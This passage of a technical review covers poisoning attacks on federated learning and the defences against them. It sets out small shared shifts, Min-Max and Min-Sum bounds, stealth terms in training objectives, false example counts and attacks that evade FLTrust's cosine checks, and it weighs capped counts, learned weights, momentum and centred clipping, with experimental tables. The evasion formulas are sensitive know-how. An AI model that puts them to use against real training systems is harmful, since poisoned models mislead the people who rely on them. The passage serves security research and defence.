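In another experiment that supports this reading, they shifted every client's parameters by the same number of σ, with no defence, and recorded the best accuracy the model reached. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 28.4% at 0.5σ and 20.9% at 1σ, close to what the trimmed mean and Krum achieved under attack. The damage seems to depend mainly on how much of the shift the aggregation rule passes on to the model.

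The attack did much less damage on MNIST. Shifting every client by 1σ lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4%, and shifting by 1.5σ lowered it to 77.8%. Baruch and colleagues suggest that on an easy task, the clients' updates soon all point in the right direction and differ less, so one σ is a smaller step.

The n − 2m variant of the trimmed mean does worse here than the ordinary version, which would move by 0.31σ. This is because a cluster of malicious values pulls the median towards itself, and the variant then keeps the values near the median. This calculation suggests that the ordinary trimmed mean would have lost less than 45%, although Baruch and colleagues say that the variants behave similarly under their attack.

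Bulyan, which combines Krum's distance-based selection with this form of trimming, did worse than trimming alone. With 51 clients and 12 malicious ones, its first stage selects 27 updates. If all 12 malicious updates are among them, the attacker's share rises from 24% to 44%. The second stage then averages only the three values nearest the median in each coordinate, and most or all of these may be malicious.

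Plain averaging lost the least accuracy because it dilutes the malicious values with all the honest ones. In the MNIST test, 24% of the updates were malicious and each was shifted by 1.5σ, so the average moved by only 0.36σ. The robust rules discard honest updates, which gives the remaining malicious ones more weight.

This doesn't make plain averaging a good choice, since a single client can move the average anywhere by sending a large enough number. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one client send such a number and use the others for the small shift. Averaging after norm clipping is a stronger candidate. In the million-parameter example, if the honest mean is near zero and the server clips norms at 10, ten malicious clients out of 50 can contribute at most 2 to the average, while a trimmed mean can be off by 4.2. The comparison depends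 on equal weights and on a clipping limit close to the honest norms, which may be hard to set if some honest clients send much larger updates than others.

The NeurIPS reviewers raised two objections about what the experiments prove. One noted that the evaluation does not state whether the 12 malicious clients could see the honest updates. If they could, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without that knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's later tests, described below, show that it does. Another reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the finding was a tautology because it showed only that defences fail when their assumptions do not hold. This reviewer thought the paper should have examined when honest clients differ too much for robust statistics to work. The abstract of the conference version by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) does put this point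 first, stating that the attack needs a high enough variance between clients and that even MNIST has it. The charge of tautology is weaker for the trimmed mean, because its theorem holds during the attack and permits an error of this size.

### Letting the honest updates set the limit

Baruch and colleagues derive z from the number of clients, without measuring how far apart the updates are. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the distances themselves. In their attacks, every malicious client sends

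v = ū + γp,

where ū is the average of the honest updates u_i known to the attacker, p is a fixed direction, and γ is the size of the step. Finding the worst update in a million dimensions is very hard. With p fixed, only the single number γ remains.

They propose two limits on γ for an attacker who does not know the server's rule. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

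max_i ‖v − u_i‖ ≤ max_{i,j} ‖u_i − u_j‖.

In the Min-Sum attack, the squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones may add up to no more than the largest such sum for an honest update:

Σ_i ‖v − u_i‖² ≤ max_i Σ_j ‖u_i − u_j‖².

The Min-Sum condition lets the malicious update lie as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update, but no further. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to N updates equals N times the point's squared distance from their average, plus a constant that is the same for every point. In the million-parameter example, the furthest honest update lies at a distance of 10 from the average, so the attack uses a shift of about 1σ.

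Min-Max gives almost the same answer when all honest deviations are perpendicular, but it can allow a larger shift in other cases. If two honest clients are each 10 from the average in opposite directions, they are 20 apart, and Min-Max allows a shift of up to 17.3 at right angles to both. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that Min-Max generally has a much larger search radius.

The most unusual honest clients thus determine how far the attacker can shift the malicious updates. Under Min-Sum, one hospital whose update lies 20 from the average, perhaps because it treats unusual patients, doubles the permitted shift for every malicious client. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes more generally that heterogeneous data make honest gradients diverge, which helps malicious ones blend in. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on MNIST and Purchase,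 every attack did more damage as the clients' data became more heterogeneous.

These malicious updates all deviate along one line, which sets them apart. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose a divide-and-conquer defence that searches for such a line.

An attacker who knows that the server uses a trimmed mean doesn't need a distance limit. The rule-specific attack then picks the γ that moves the trimmed mean furthest from ū. Its malicious updates may lie far outside the honest group, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a server that also checks distances.

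### Measured losses under the trimmed mean

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of clients were malicious and the server trimmed b = m values at each end. In each cell, the first figure is for an attacker who sees every honest update, and the second is for one who has only the malicious clients' own data. AlexNet and VGG11 are image networks, and FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, each treated as a client.

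| Data | Accuracy, no attack | Fang and colleagues | Baruch and colleagues | Min-Sum | Min-Max | Rule-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.7% | 15.8 / 12.9 | 22.8 / 19.4 | 33.5 / 27.9 | 41.6 / 38.7 | 45.8 / 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 25.2 / 22.2 | 28.4 / 24.2 | 23.6 / 20.4 | 34.5 / 33.9 | 37.2 / 36.8 |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 1.8 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 14.6 | 16.9 / 26.8 | 23.4 / 22.2 |
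| MNIST | 96.2% | 1.8 / 1.7 | 6.4 / 5.1 | 9.3 / 8.5 | 11.6 / 8.9 | 11.0 / 10.6 |
| FEMNIST | 86.7% | 7.2 / 7.9 | 19.1 / 14.4 | 26.8 / 25.2 | 29.7 / 24.7 | 24.3 / 20.1 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr stress that their attack does more damage than that of Fang and colleagues, at 11.0 points against 1.8 on MNIST (their text gives 1.2 instead of 1.8) and 23.4 against 1.8 on Purchase. These figures assume the attacker sees every honest update, but they barely change otherwise, at 10.6 against 1.7 on MNIST and 22.2 against 1.6 on Purchase. Min-Max, which respects a distance limit and needs no knowledge of the aggregation rule, did nearly as much damage as the rule-specific attack on most of the data sets, and more on FEMNIST.

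The large gap to Fang and colleagues' older attack is puzzling, because that attack already puts its values past the honest extreme, where moving them further changes nothing. If both attacks push each coordinate the same way, they should move the result equally far. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr chose a different direction on CIFAR-10, which may explain the gap there. But on MNIST and Purchase, their chosen directions oppose the honest mean in every coordinate, as in the older attack.

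The absolute losses in the table are better evidence than the claim that one attack is six or thirteen times as strong as another, because the paper's explanation for that gap is incomplete. It says the older attack does poorly when clients' data are identically distributed, but that would not explain why two attacks that push every coordinate the same way differ so much on the same data.

Baruch and colleagues' attack also looks weak here, perhaps mostly because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set z from the numbers of clients. For 20% malicious clients, the two versions of the formula give a z between about 0.25 and 0.5, whereas Baruch and colleagues used z = 1 on CIFAR-10.

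Small differences in the table mean little because each figure is an average of only three runs. On Purchase, Min-Max did ten points more damage when the attacker could not see the honest updates than when it could. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reversals to randomness between runs.

The results for Krum show that stealth depends heavily on the check. On MNIST, when the attacker could see the honest updates, Min-Sum lowered Krum's accuracy by 28.5 points and Min-Max lowered it by 0.1. Min-Max limits the distance to the furthest honest update, whereas Krum sums the distances to the nearest updates, so an update can satisfy Min-Max and still score poorly under Krum.

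On Purchase, Baruch and colleagues' attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points, from 62.1%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the small added noise acted as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another possible explanation is that, with z below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest mean than any honest update is, so Krum did better by adopting it than one honest client's noisy update.

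### Measurements since 2025

The small-shift attack remains a standard test for new defences, but its strength varies between papers. Lesaignoux and colleagues fix z at 1.5 in their 2026 experiments, while *XFED* describes a z between 0 and 1. Results reported "under the Baruch attack" may therefore involve quite different shifts.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a steep decline in the trimmed mean's accuracy under this attack. The table shows that accuracy in two settings, labelled q = 0.6 and q = 0.9. The q = 0.9 setting was harder for all the rules compared.

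| Malicious clients | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.6 | 42.4% | 30.5% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| q = 0.9 | 30.2% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Random guessing among a hundred classes would give an accuracy of 1%. With 40% malicious clients and q = 0.6, a different attack in the same comparison left the trimmed mean at 29.2%, so a high attacker share did not by itself destroy the model. But with 10% malicious clients, the small shift did slightly less harm than the other attack.

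One likely reason for the steepness is that controlling a larger share of clients helps the attacker in two ways. Malicious values make up more of what survives trimming, and the formula for z permits a larger shift because fewer honest clients need to have values beyond it. With 50 clients, the preprint's formula gives a z of about 0.2 when the attacker controls 10% of them and about 1.2 at 40%.

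Some recent tests still give the attacker full knowledge. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) runs Baruch and colleagues' attack against a trimmed mean and assumes that the malicious clients observe every message between the server and the honest clients. This assumption suits a worst-case test of a defence, though Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's figures suggest that it changes the result of the small-shift attack by only a few points.

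### Stealth as part of the attacker's training objective

The attacks so far work out a permitted distance and stay within it. An attacker can also make closeness to the honest updates one of several goals in training. Bhagoji and colleagues did this in 2018 for targeted poisoning by a single malicious client. The client trains its update u to minimise

λ·L_target + L_train + ρ‖u − ū_prev‖.

L_target measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's label to the chosen inputs. L_train is the ordinary error on the client's own data, and minimizing it keeps the model accurate enough to pass a validation test. The last term is the distance between the client's update and the average of the other clients' updates from the previous round, which is used because the client can't see their current updates. The constants λ and ρ set the relative weights of the terms.

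In tests with ten clients on Fashion-MNIST, the server flagged a client if the model built from its update was more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the model built from the other clients' combined updates. The malicious update never passed this check without the two stealth terms, but passed in 10 of 15 rounds when they were added. Its distances from the other updates were then close to the distances between honest clients' updates. A version of the attack that alternated between training for the target and training for stealth passed in almost every round.

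In experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues, Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. With coordinate-wise median aggregation, the model gave the wrong label with about 0.9 confidence in 11 of 14 rounds. The experiments did not include the trimmed mean.

Baruch and colleagues tested a targeted version of their own attack that combines a distance penalty with a hard limit of 0.2σ per coordinate. On MNIST, the model trained with their trimmed mean gave a chosen image the attacker's label more than 95% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 96.1% without an attack. A shift this small would do little as untargeted poisoning, but here the attacker needed to change the model's label for only one image.

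### Poisoned models with ordinary norms

A server can also trim by norm without setting a fixed limit. Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, propose such a rule for smart electricity grids and then an attack that evades it. The server computes the norm of each client's model, drops the models with the largest and smallest norms, and averages the rest. A very large norm may indicate that an attacker has scaled up the model's parameters, and a very small one may indicate that a client trained badly or malfunctioned.

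The rule was tested on classifying voltage signals as normal or as one of four kinds of disturbance, using ten clients with heterogeneous data, six to ten of which took part in each round. Without an attack, the rule did not reduce accuracy, which reached 100%. In every setting but one, it also stopped an older attack that scales up its parameters. The exception was when three of the ten clients were malicious and only six took part in each round.

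The paper's own attack is targeted poisoning, meant to make the model label one kind of disturbance as another without affecting the other classes. The malicious client adds a term to its training objective that penalises any difference between its model's norm and that of a model trained without poisoning. The client doesn't scale up its model's parameters.

The poisoned models passed the norm rule in more than 70% of the rounds in which they took part. But the rule always drops exactly two models, so a model picked at random would pass 67% of the time with six participants and 80% with ten. With one malicious client among six participants, the poisoned model passed 73% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. The rule cannot distinguish a poisoned model with an ordinary norm from an honest one. With two malicious clients among ten participants, the poisoned models passed 99% of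 the time, more often than an average honest client's model would.

A single malicious client had almost no effect on the targeted class even when its model survived the checks, because the honest models outweighed it. With two malicious clients out of ten, and six clients participating in each round, the global model mislabelled the targeted class 77% of the time, averaged over 100 rounds, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 99%.

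In Zhang and Sikdar's results for this attack, the 77% fell to 20% under a trimmed mean, and the attack failed completely when all ten clients took part. Matching one overall norm does not keep individual parameters within the honest range, and a trimmed mean drops the values that fall outside it. These results count against their argument that removing whole models is safer than trimming each parameter separately because a coordinated attacker can spread its changes over many parameters.

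They also adapted Fang and colleagues' attack to the same target. With three malicious clients and six participants, it succeeded 88% of the time against the trimmed mean and 81% against the norm rule. With two malicious clients it failed against both, and the norm rule accepted its models in only 33% of rounds, half the rate expected by chance.

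## Weighted averages and who sets the weights

In a weighted average, a client's influence on the model is its weight times the norm of its update. Clipping limits the norm, and the usual checks apply to the update's distance, range and direction. None of these covers the weight, which by default comes from a number the client reports.

Suppose ten clients hold 1,000 examples each, so each has a weight of 0.1. If the server clips update norms at 3, one client can move the model by at most 0.3 per round. If that client instead declares 9,000 examples, the declared total rises to 18,000, the client's weight rises to 0.5, and the same clipped update moves the model by 1.5, five times as far. Even if the nine honest clients all sent the same update of length 3, the tenth could cancel it by sending the opposite.

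A single client has to exaggerate more in a larger group. To get half the weight among 100 clients with 1,000 examples each, it would have to declare 99,000. But ten colluding clients could get half the weight between them by declaring 9,000 each.

With equal weights, plain averaging lost less accuracy than trimming under small shared shifts. False counts can also reverse that result. If attackers make up 10% of the clients but hold half the weight, a shared shift of 1σ moves the weighted average by 0.5σ instead of 0.1σ. With the same share of attackers, a trimmed mean that counts clients equally can move by at most 0.21σ.

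### What false counts did in experiments

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, named this the weight attack and described two forms. A malicious client can hold an ordinary amount of data and declare far more, or it can hold very little and declare an ordinary amount. They tested only the second form, because a server might question an unusual count.

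The test used 20 clients and the CIFAR-10 dataset. Honest clients had 2,500 images each and malicious ones had 100, but all received equal weight. With eight malicious clients, 2.6% of the training images therefore had 40% of the weight. Accuracy fell by about 20% when the server used Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates, or FABA, which discards the updates furthest from the mean. Reversing labels or the sign of the updates reduced accuracy by only 2–5% under the same two rules. With ten malicious clients, accuracy ended at 20% under Multi-Krum and FABA, but fell by only about 10% under the median. The test did not include the trimmed mean.

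Some of this loss must come from having fewer training images, but probably not much. A server that filters out clients with reversed labels also goes without their images, and the resulting loss was at most 5%. Selection by distance may have increased the loss. Training on 100 images usually takes fewer steps than training on 2,500, so the resulting updates are likely to be shorter and closer together, and Multi-Krum tends to select updates that are close together.

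The false declarations mattered less here than the attack's name suggests, because a server that ignores declared counts would have given these clients the same weight that the false counts gave them.

In *UA-FedRec*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested malicious clients that overstate their number of examples but keep it plausible. Their setting was news recommendation, where the number of examples varies widely between readers. On MIND, a public data set from Microsoft's news site, clients had 3.14 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 3.00 and a maximum of 62. The malicious clients declared 12 examples, three standard deviations above the average. This gave each of them nearly four times the average weight, yet some honest readers had five times the declared number of examples.

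The server picked 50 clients per round, and 1% of all clients were malicious, so about 60% of rounds included no malicious clients. When one took part, its declared count raised its weight from 2% to about 7%. It also sent a poisoned update that pushed the representations of similar articles apart, with a norm close to the range of honest updates.

The table shows the AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader ignored. Random ranking scores 50. Feeds is a second data set, from Microsoft's news app, and the recommendation model is NRMS.

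| Server's rule | MIND, no attack | MIND, attack | Feeds, no attack | Feeds, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 66.7 | 55.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 |
| Norm clipping, then weighted average | 66.9 | 57.0 | 65.0 | 59.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.8 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 61.0 |

On MIND, the attack removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over random ranking. Clipping recovered only about one point, as expected when the norms are ordinary and the server still weights by declared counts. False counts alone don't explain these losses, since Yi and colleagues found that the attack became weaker when the malicious clients either declared their true counts or stopped distorting the similarity between articles.

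### Capping the declared counts

The server could limit how much weight a client can get from its declared count. *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) proposes replacing every declared count above a cap U with U. Choosing U requires an estimate of the largest share of clients that could be malicious, and the largest share of the total weight that the aggregation rule can tolerate from them. For a weighted median, the tolerable share must be below one half.

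The server then looks for the highest cap at which the clients with the largest counts, up to the assumed malicious share, hold no more than the tolerable weight. Malicious clients have the most weight when they are those clients, so their combined weight stays within the limit whatever counts they declare.

In the ten-client example, suppose the server assumes that one client in ten may be malicious and allows it at most 20% of the weight. The other nine clients have 9,000 examples between them, so the cap U on declared examples must satisfy U/(9,000 + U) ≤ 0.2. The largest such cap is 2,250. It reduces the false count from 9,000 to 2,250 and the client's weight from 0.5 to 0.2. Declaring ten million examples would give the client the same weight. If the server also clips update norms at 3, that client can move the model by at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

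The guarantee weakens as the server chooses to tolerate a larger share. In their experiments, Portnoy and colleagues assumed that 10% of clients were malicious and allowed them 50% of the weight. With those settings, the cap in the ten-client example is exactly 9,000, and the false declaration passes unchanged.

Those experiments used much cruder lies. In one, a single client claimed to have ten million examples, which gave it over 99% of the weight, although the entire MNIST training set has only 60,000 images. Without a cap, accuracy fell below random guessing, even with a weighted median or a weighted trimmed mean. With the cap and either of those two rules, training remained stable when 10% of the clients were malicious. But the malicious clients either reversed their labels or sent back the negative of the current model, so the experiments do not show how well a cap works against small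 shared shifts.

Trimming failed without a cap because the server applied the weights only after trimming. The journal version, *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (2022), defines a trimmed mean that drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end and then weights the remaining values by their counts. In the earlier example with honest values from 0.6 to 1.4, two malicious clients could lower an ordinary trimmed mean from 1.0 to 0.9. If one of them sends 0.5 and the other sends 0.7 with an enormous count, the server drops 0.5 and 0.6 from the bottom, keeps 0.7 and returns almost exactly that value. The attacker has therefore chosen the result, although it is still within the honest range.

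A cap also reduces the influence of honest clients with a lot of data. The client reporting 9,000 examples may be telling the truth; it could, for example, be a large hospital among nine small clinics. The server can't distinguish it from a liar, so its weight also falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and each of its records counts a quarter as much as a clinic's. This makes training somewhat less efficient if all the sites treat similar patients. If the hospital's patients are different, the cap changes the training objective, and Portnoy and colleagues derive a bound on that change.

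Capping the counts keeps this drawback small but cannot remove it. The journal version proves that no other way of lowering the counts meets the same weight limit with a smaller total change. In the experiments without an attack, capped counts gave about the same accuracy as true ones. This was a fair test because the data were very unequal, but a server guarding against more attackers would need a lower cap. As the assumed malicious share approaches the tolerated weight, the cap falls until every client has the same weight.

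### Estimating the counts instead

*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents FedDua, a method for estimating how much data a client used. In ordinary training, each step changes the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient for one batch of examples. Dividing the total change by the learning rate and the average gradient therefore gives the approximate number of steps, and multiplying by the batch size gives the number of examples. If a parameter changed by 10, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an average gradient of 2, the client took about 50 steps. With batches of 20, that is one pass over 1,000 examples.

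A real update has many parameters, and using its norm can make this calculation badly wrong. FedDua therefore adds a small network to each client's model to learn a correction factor. The server works out in advance how this factor is distributed for different amounts of data. When a client's factor does not fit the expected distribution, the server uses the estimated count instead of the declared one and warns the client. The server can exclude a client that keeps misreporting.

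In the tests, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round, and one client tripled its declared count. If the ten had equal amounts of data, this would raise its weight from 10% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the false count lowered accuracy by 2.58% to 3.79%, depending on which of four training algorithms the clients used. Across these algorithms and three image data sets, FedDua improved accuracy by 3.17% on average, which nearly restored the level reached with honest counts.

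These figures suggest that a moderately false count does limited damage when the client's update is not poisoned. Wu, Jin and colleagues did not test false counts combined with poisoned updates, and FedDua may be much weaker against that combination. The client supplies both the average gradient and the correction factor, and could falsify them too. The method also estimates the number of training steps rather than distinct examples, so many passes over a small data set could look like one pass over a large one.

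### Counting every client equally

Because the ordinary trimmed mean counts every client once, a false count has no effect on it, but neither does a true one.

Averaging clients equally can make the result much noisier when some have far less data than others. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, 20 clients hold 30,800 images in total, and eight of them have only 100 each. Suppose those eight are honest and simply have little data. For a single gradient step on identically distributed data, an equal average would be as noisy as a gradient from only about 4,700 images, because the eight noisiest updates get 40% of the weight. Weighting by true counts would make full use of all 30,800 images.

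Portnoy and colleagues found that ignoring counts reduced accuracy when nobody attacked, most of all with the median. Yi and colleagues also saw large losses without an attack. On MIND, the trimmed mean lowered the AUC from 66.7 to 63.6, and the median lowered it to 56.1, about as much harm as the complete attack did to a server with no defence. Because of these losses, Yi and colleagues left both rules out of their attack tests. Ignoring counts may not be the main cause, since both rules also discard the values of minorities, and readers of unusual news are a minority for many parameters.

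### Weights from a trusted data set

A server can also calculate weights from the updates and ignore what clients declare. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs a small clean data set on the server, as validation does. In each round, the server trains its own update on these data and computes the cosine similarity between it and each client's update. The client's trust score is this cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then scales all the updates to the same length and averages them in proportion to their scores. If three clients have cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, their weights are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

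FLTrust controls both the weight and the norm of each update, and it works well against the attacks described so far. The survey by Shi and colleagues rated it as highly accurate and listed no limit on the number of attackers it can withstand. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran four standard attacks on Fashion-MNIST with 20% malicious clients. When all clients took part in every round, FLTrust's error reached at most 0.114 with identically distributed data, compared with 0.107 without an attack, and at most 0.126 with heterogeneous data, compared with 0.115. Many of the malicious updates pointed away from the server's own update and received no weight.

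But a high score means only that an update resembles the server's, and honest updates may not resemble it much. In the earlier million-parameter example, the honest mean had norm 5 and each client deviated from it by 10. If the server's update is as noisy as a client's, its cosine with a typical honest update is only 0.2. The average of ten honest updates is much less noisy, so its cosine with the server's update is 0.38. If ten of 50 clients colluded and each sent such an average, they would get 32% of the weight instead of 20%, even without poisoning their updates.

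Guo and colleagues started from a similar point, the average of the malicious clients' honestly trained updates. Their method confines an existing attack to a small part of the network and rescales the result so that its overall direction and distance look normal. Nearly all the parameters keep honest values, and these mostly determine the cosine similarity to the server's update. The poisoned updates were at least as close in direction to that update as honest ones, so they received higher weights.

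The table shows FLTrust's error rates with identically distributed data. Each cell lists the rate for the original attack first, then the rate for the same attack confined to a small part of the network.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST, 10% malicious | Fashion-MNIST, 20% | MNIST, 20% | CIFAR-10, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.051 | 0.48 |
| Reversed and enlarged updates | 0.109 / 0.116 | 0.114 / 0.115 | 0.059 / 0.093 | 0.47 / 0.88 |
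| Fang and colleagues, against trimming | 0.111 / 0.139 | 0.109 / 0.576 | 0.065 / 0.109 | 0.50 / 0.87 |
| Fang and colleagues, against Krum | 0.108 / 0.118 | 0.109 / 0.155 | 0.061 / 0.082 | 0.54 / 0.89 |
| Min-Max | 0.108 / 0.129 | 0.110 / 0.303 | 0.082 / 0.106 | 0.50 / 0.71 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the most alarming because random guessing would give an error of 0.90, although that model was already wrong nearly half the time without an attack. On the other data sets, the outcome depended heavily on the type of attack and the share of malicious clients. The attack that raised the error to 0.576 with 20% malicious clients raised it to only 0.139 with 10%, and reversed updates still had almost no effect on Fashion-MNIST. Guo and colleagues tried six variants of their method and reported the most effective, so an attacker who had to choose one in advance might do less damage.

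*Poisoning with A Pill* (2026), the published version, reports that error rates more than doubled on average across all the defences tested and rose up to sevenfold. The trimmed mean was one of those defences. On Fashion-MNIST with 20% malicious clients, its error under the attack designed against trimming was 0.219, compared with 0.576 for FLTrust. Changes that barely affect the overall cosine may still stand out in their own coordinates. FLTrust did better than the trimmed mean against the other three attacks, but only slightly against Min-Max.

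Guo and colleagues then built a stricter version of FLTrust that divides each cosine by the distance between the client's update and the server's. With identically distributed data, it kept the error at or below 0.167 under three of the attacks, but the attack designed against trimming still raised it to 0.629. With heterogeneous data, Min-Max also raised the error substantially, to 0.327. The cosine and the distance each reduce the whole update to one number, so combining them does not reveal a change that is small in both.

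### Weights learned during training

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* proposes FedLAW, a method that needs no trusted data. The server adjusts the weights along with the model to minimise the weighted training loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be above zero. With 200 clients, s = 120 and t = 1/120, the server would have to exclude 80 clients and weight the rest equally. A higher cap lets it give more weight to honest clients with data that few other clients have.

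Each step takes two exchanges. In the first, the clients send their gradients, and the server uses the old weights to build a trial model. In the second, the clients return the trial model's loss on their own data, together with new gradients. A client's weight rises if its first gradient points in the same direction as the weighted average of the new ones, and falls in proportion to the loss it reports. The server then keeps the s largest weights and adjusts them to stay within the cap.

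Declared example counts no longer matter, but the server still relies on clients to report their own losses. A separate theorem covers false losses. The main theorem assumes that no malicious update is longer than the longest honest one, which the server is meant to ensure by clipping. If each client's weight is capped at t and updates are clipped, m malicious clients can contribute at most m × t times the clipping limit, whatever they report.

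On CIFAR-10 with moderately heterogeneous data, when 40% of clients were malicious and reversed their labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy and the next best rule, Bulyan, reached 62.2%. FedLAW's lead was smaller against reversed gradients on more heterogeneous data, 59.4% to 56.2%. Against the small shared shifts of Baruch and colleagues, it did about as well as the best existing rules. Learned weights seem to help most when malicious updates point in a clearly different direction from honest ones, whereas a small shift added to the honest mean can leave its direction almost unchanged.

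## How small shifts add up over many rounds

A server that checks each round separately compares each malicious shift with the spread of honest updates in that round. But training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and the final model depends on the sum of the shifts.

Suppose an attacker moves the model by 1 in every round. If the directions are random and the model has many parameters, any two directions are almost perpendicular. The squared distances then roughly add up, so after 100 rounds the model has moved by about √100 = 10. If the direction never changes, the model has moved by 100.

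Sampling errors in honest updates behave like the random steps. With 80 honest clients, the error of their average is about σ/√80 = 0.11σ per coordinate in one round and 1.1σ over 100 rounds. Twenty malicious clients that shift their updates by 1σ move a trimmed mean by 0.31σ in one round, as calculated earlier, and by 31σ over 100 rounds. The total shift grows from about three to 28 times the sampling error, although every malicious value stays 1σ from the honest mean.

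Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, isolated the effect of accumulating shifts by running two versions of Baruch and colleagues' attack against a trimmed mean. In the original version, the malicious clients shift their updates the same way in every round. In the other, they reverse the shift each round, so every update is just as far from the honest mean but successive shifts cancel. Training converged normally with the reversals. The original shifts keep their direction because they are a fixed multiple of the honest spread, which changes slowly. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between one round's shift and the next averaged 0.94.

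The 31σ figure leaves out the honest clients' response, which grows as the model drifts. If a parameter is a distance x from its best value and its loss is ½μx², where μ is the curvature, the honest gradient pulls it back with strength μx. A constant push b moves it only until x = b/μ, where the extra loss is b²/(2μ). With b = 0.31, the parameter stops 0.31 from its best value if μ is 1, but 31 away if μ is 0.01. Small shifts therefore do the most damage in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

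### Why a server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a rule that uses only the current round's updates cannot avoid this kind of error. They assume that all honest clients minimise the same smooth loss, and that their gradients are correct on average with a variance of at most σ². The attacker controls a fraction δ of the clients, always the same ones, and sees everything the honest clients compute.

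A memoryless rule gives the same output if the clients' names are shuffled between rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues show that, for any such rule, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least on the order of δσ²/μ. More rounds do not remove this gap, provided there are enough malicious clients (about 40 for 8,000 rounds). The result covers the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Bulyan.

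A simplified case shows why small shifts can add up when the server ignores earlier rounds. In each round, the server receives about ninety 0s and ten 1s from 100 clients. The 1s could come from ten malicious clients, in which case the honest mean is 0, or all the clients could be honest, each with a 10% chance of drawing a batch that gives a 1, in which case the true mean is 0.1. An averaging rule that uses only the current round returns the same result either way, so in one of the two cases it must be wrong by at least 0.05, in the same direction every round. A server that records what each client sends can soon distinguish the cases, because after 100 rounds either the same ten clients have sent a 1 every time or all 100 clients have sent about ten 1s each.

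Memory helps only if the attacker keeps the same clients. If the attacker could control a different group each round, the lower bound would apply to every rule. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which a consortium of hospitals could easily do. When the clients are mobile phones, most return too rarely to build a useful history.

### Momentum and centred clipping

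The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose has two parts. First, each client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient g:

m_t = (1 − β)g_t + βm_{t−1}.

With β = 0.9, the latest gradient counts for 10% of the average, the one before it for 9%, and so on. Independent sampling errors partly cancel, and once the average has settled, its variance is (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient. The standard deviation of the honest values therefore shrinks from σ to 0.23σ with β = 0.9, and to 0.07σ with β = 0.99. A shift that malicious clients repeat every round does not cancel, so a repeated shift of 1σ puts their values 4 of these smaller standard deviations from the mean with β = 0.9 and 14 with β = 0.99, and they have to reduce the shift to stay inconspicuous.

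Second, the server combines these averages by centred clipping. Norm clipping limits an update's distance from zero, while centred clipping limits its distance from a reference point v, normally the previous round's aggregate:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (m_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖).

Suppose that v is 10, the limit τ is 2, and three clients send 11, 11 and −50, which differ from v by 1, 1 and −60. The server shortens the last difference to −2, so the differences average zero and the result stays at 10. A plain average would be −9.3. Because momentum changes slowly, successive aggregates tend to be close together, and the server can set τ well below the norm of an honest update.

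Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared gradient approaches zero as training continues. Apart from constants, the attacker's only effect is to multiply the number of rounds needed by 1 + δn, where n is the number of clients and δ is the malicious share. With ten malicious clients out of 100, this factor is 11. But the constants are large. The guarantee for centred clipping covers an attacker share of at most 10%, and at that share it permits an error of about 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these constants.

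They tested the remedy on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious. Without momentum, Baruch and colleagues' attack substantially lowered accuracy under every robust rule, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved accuracy under all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy without an attack.

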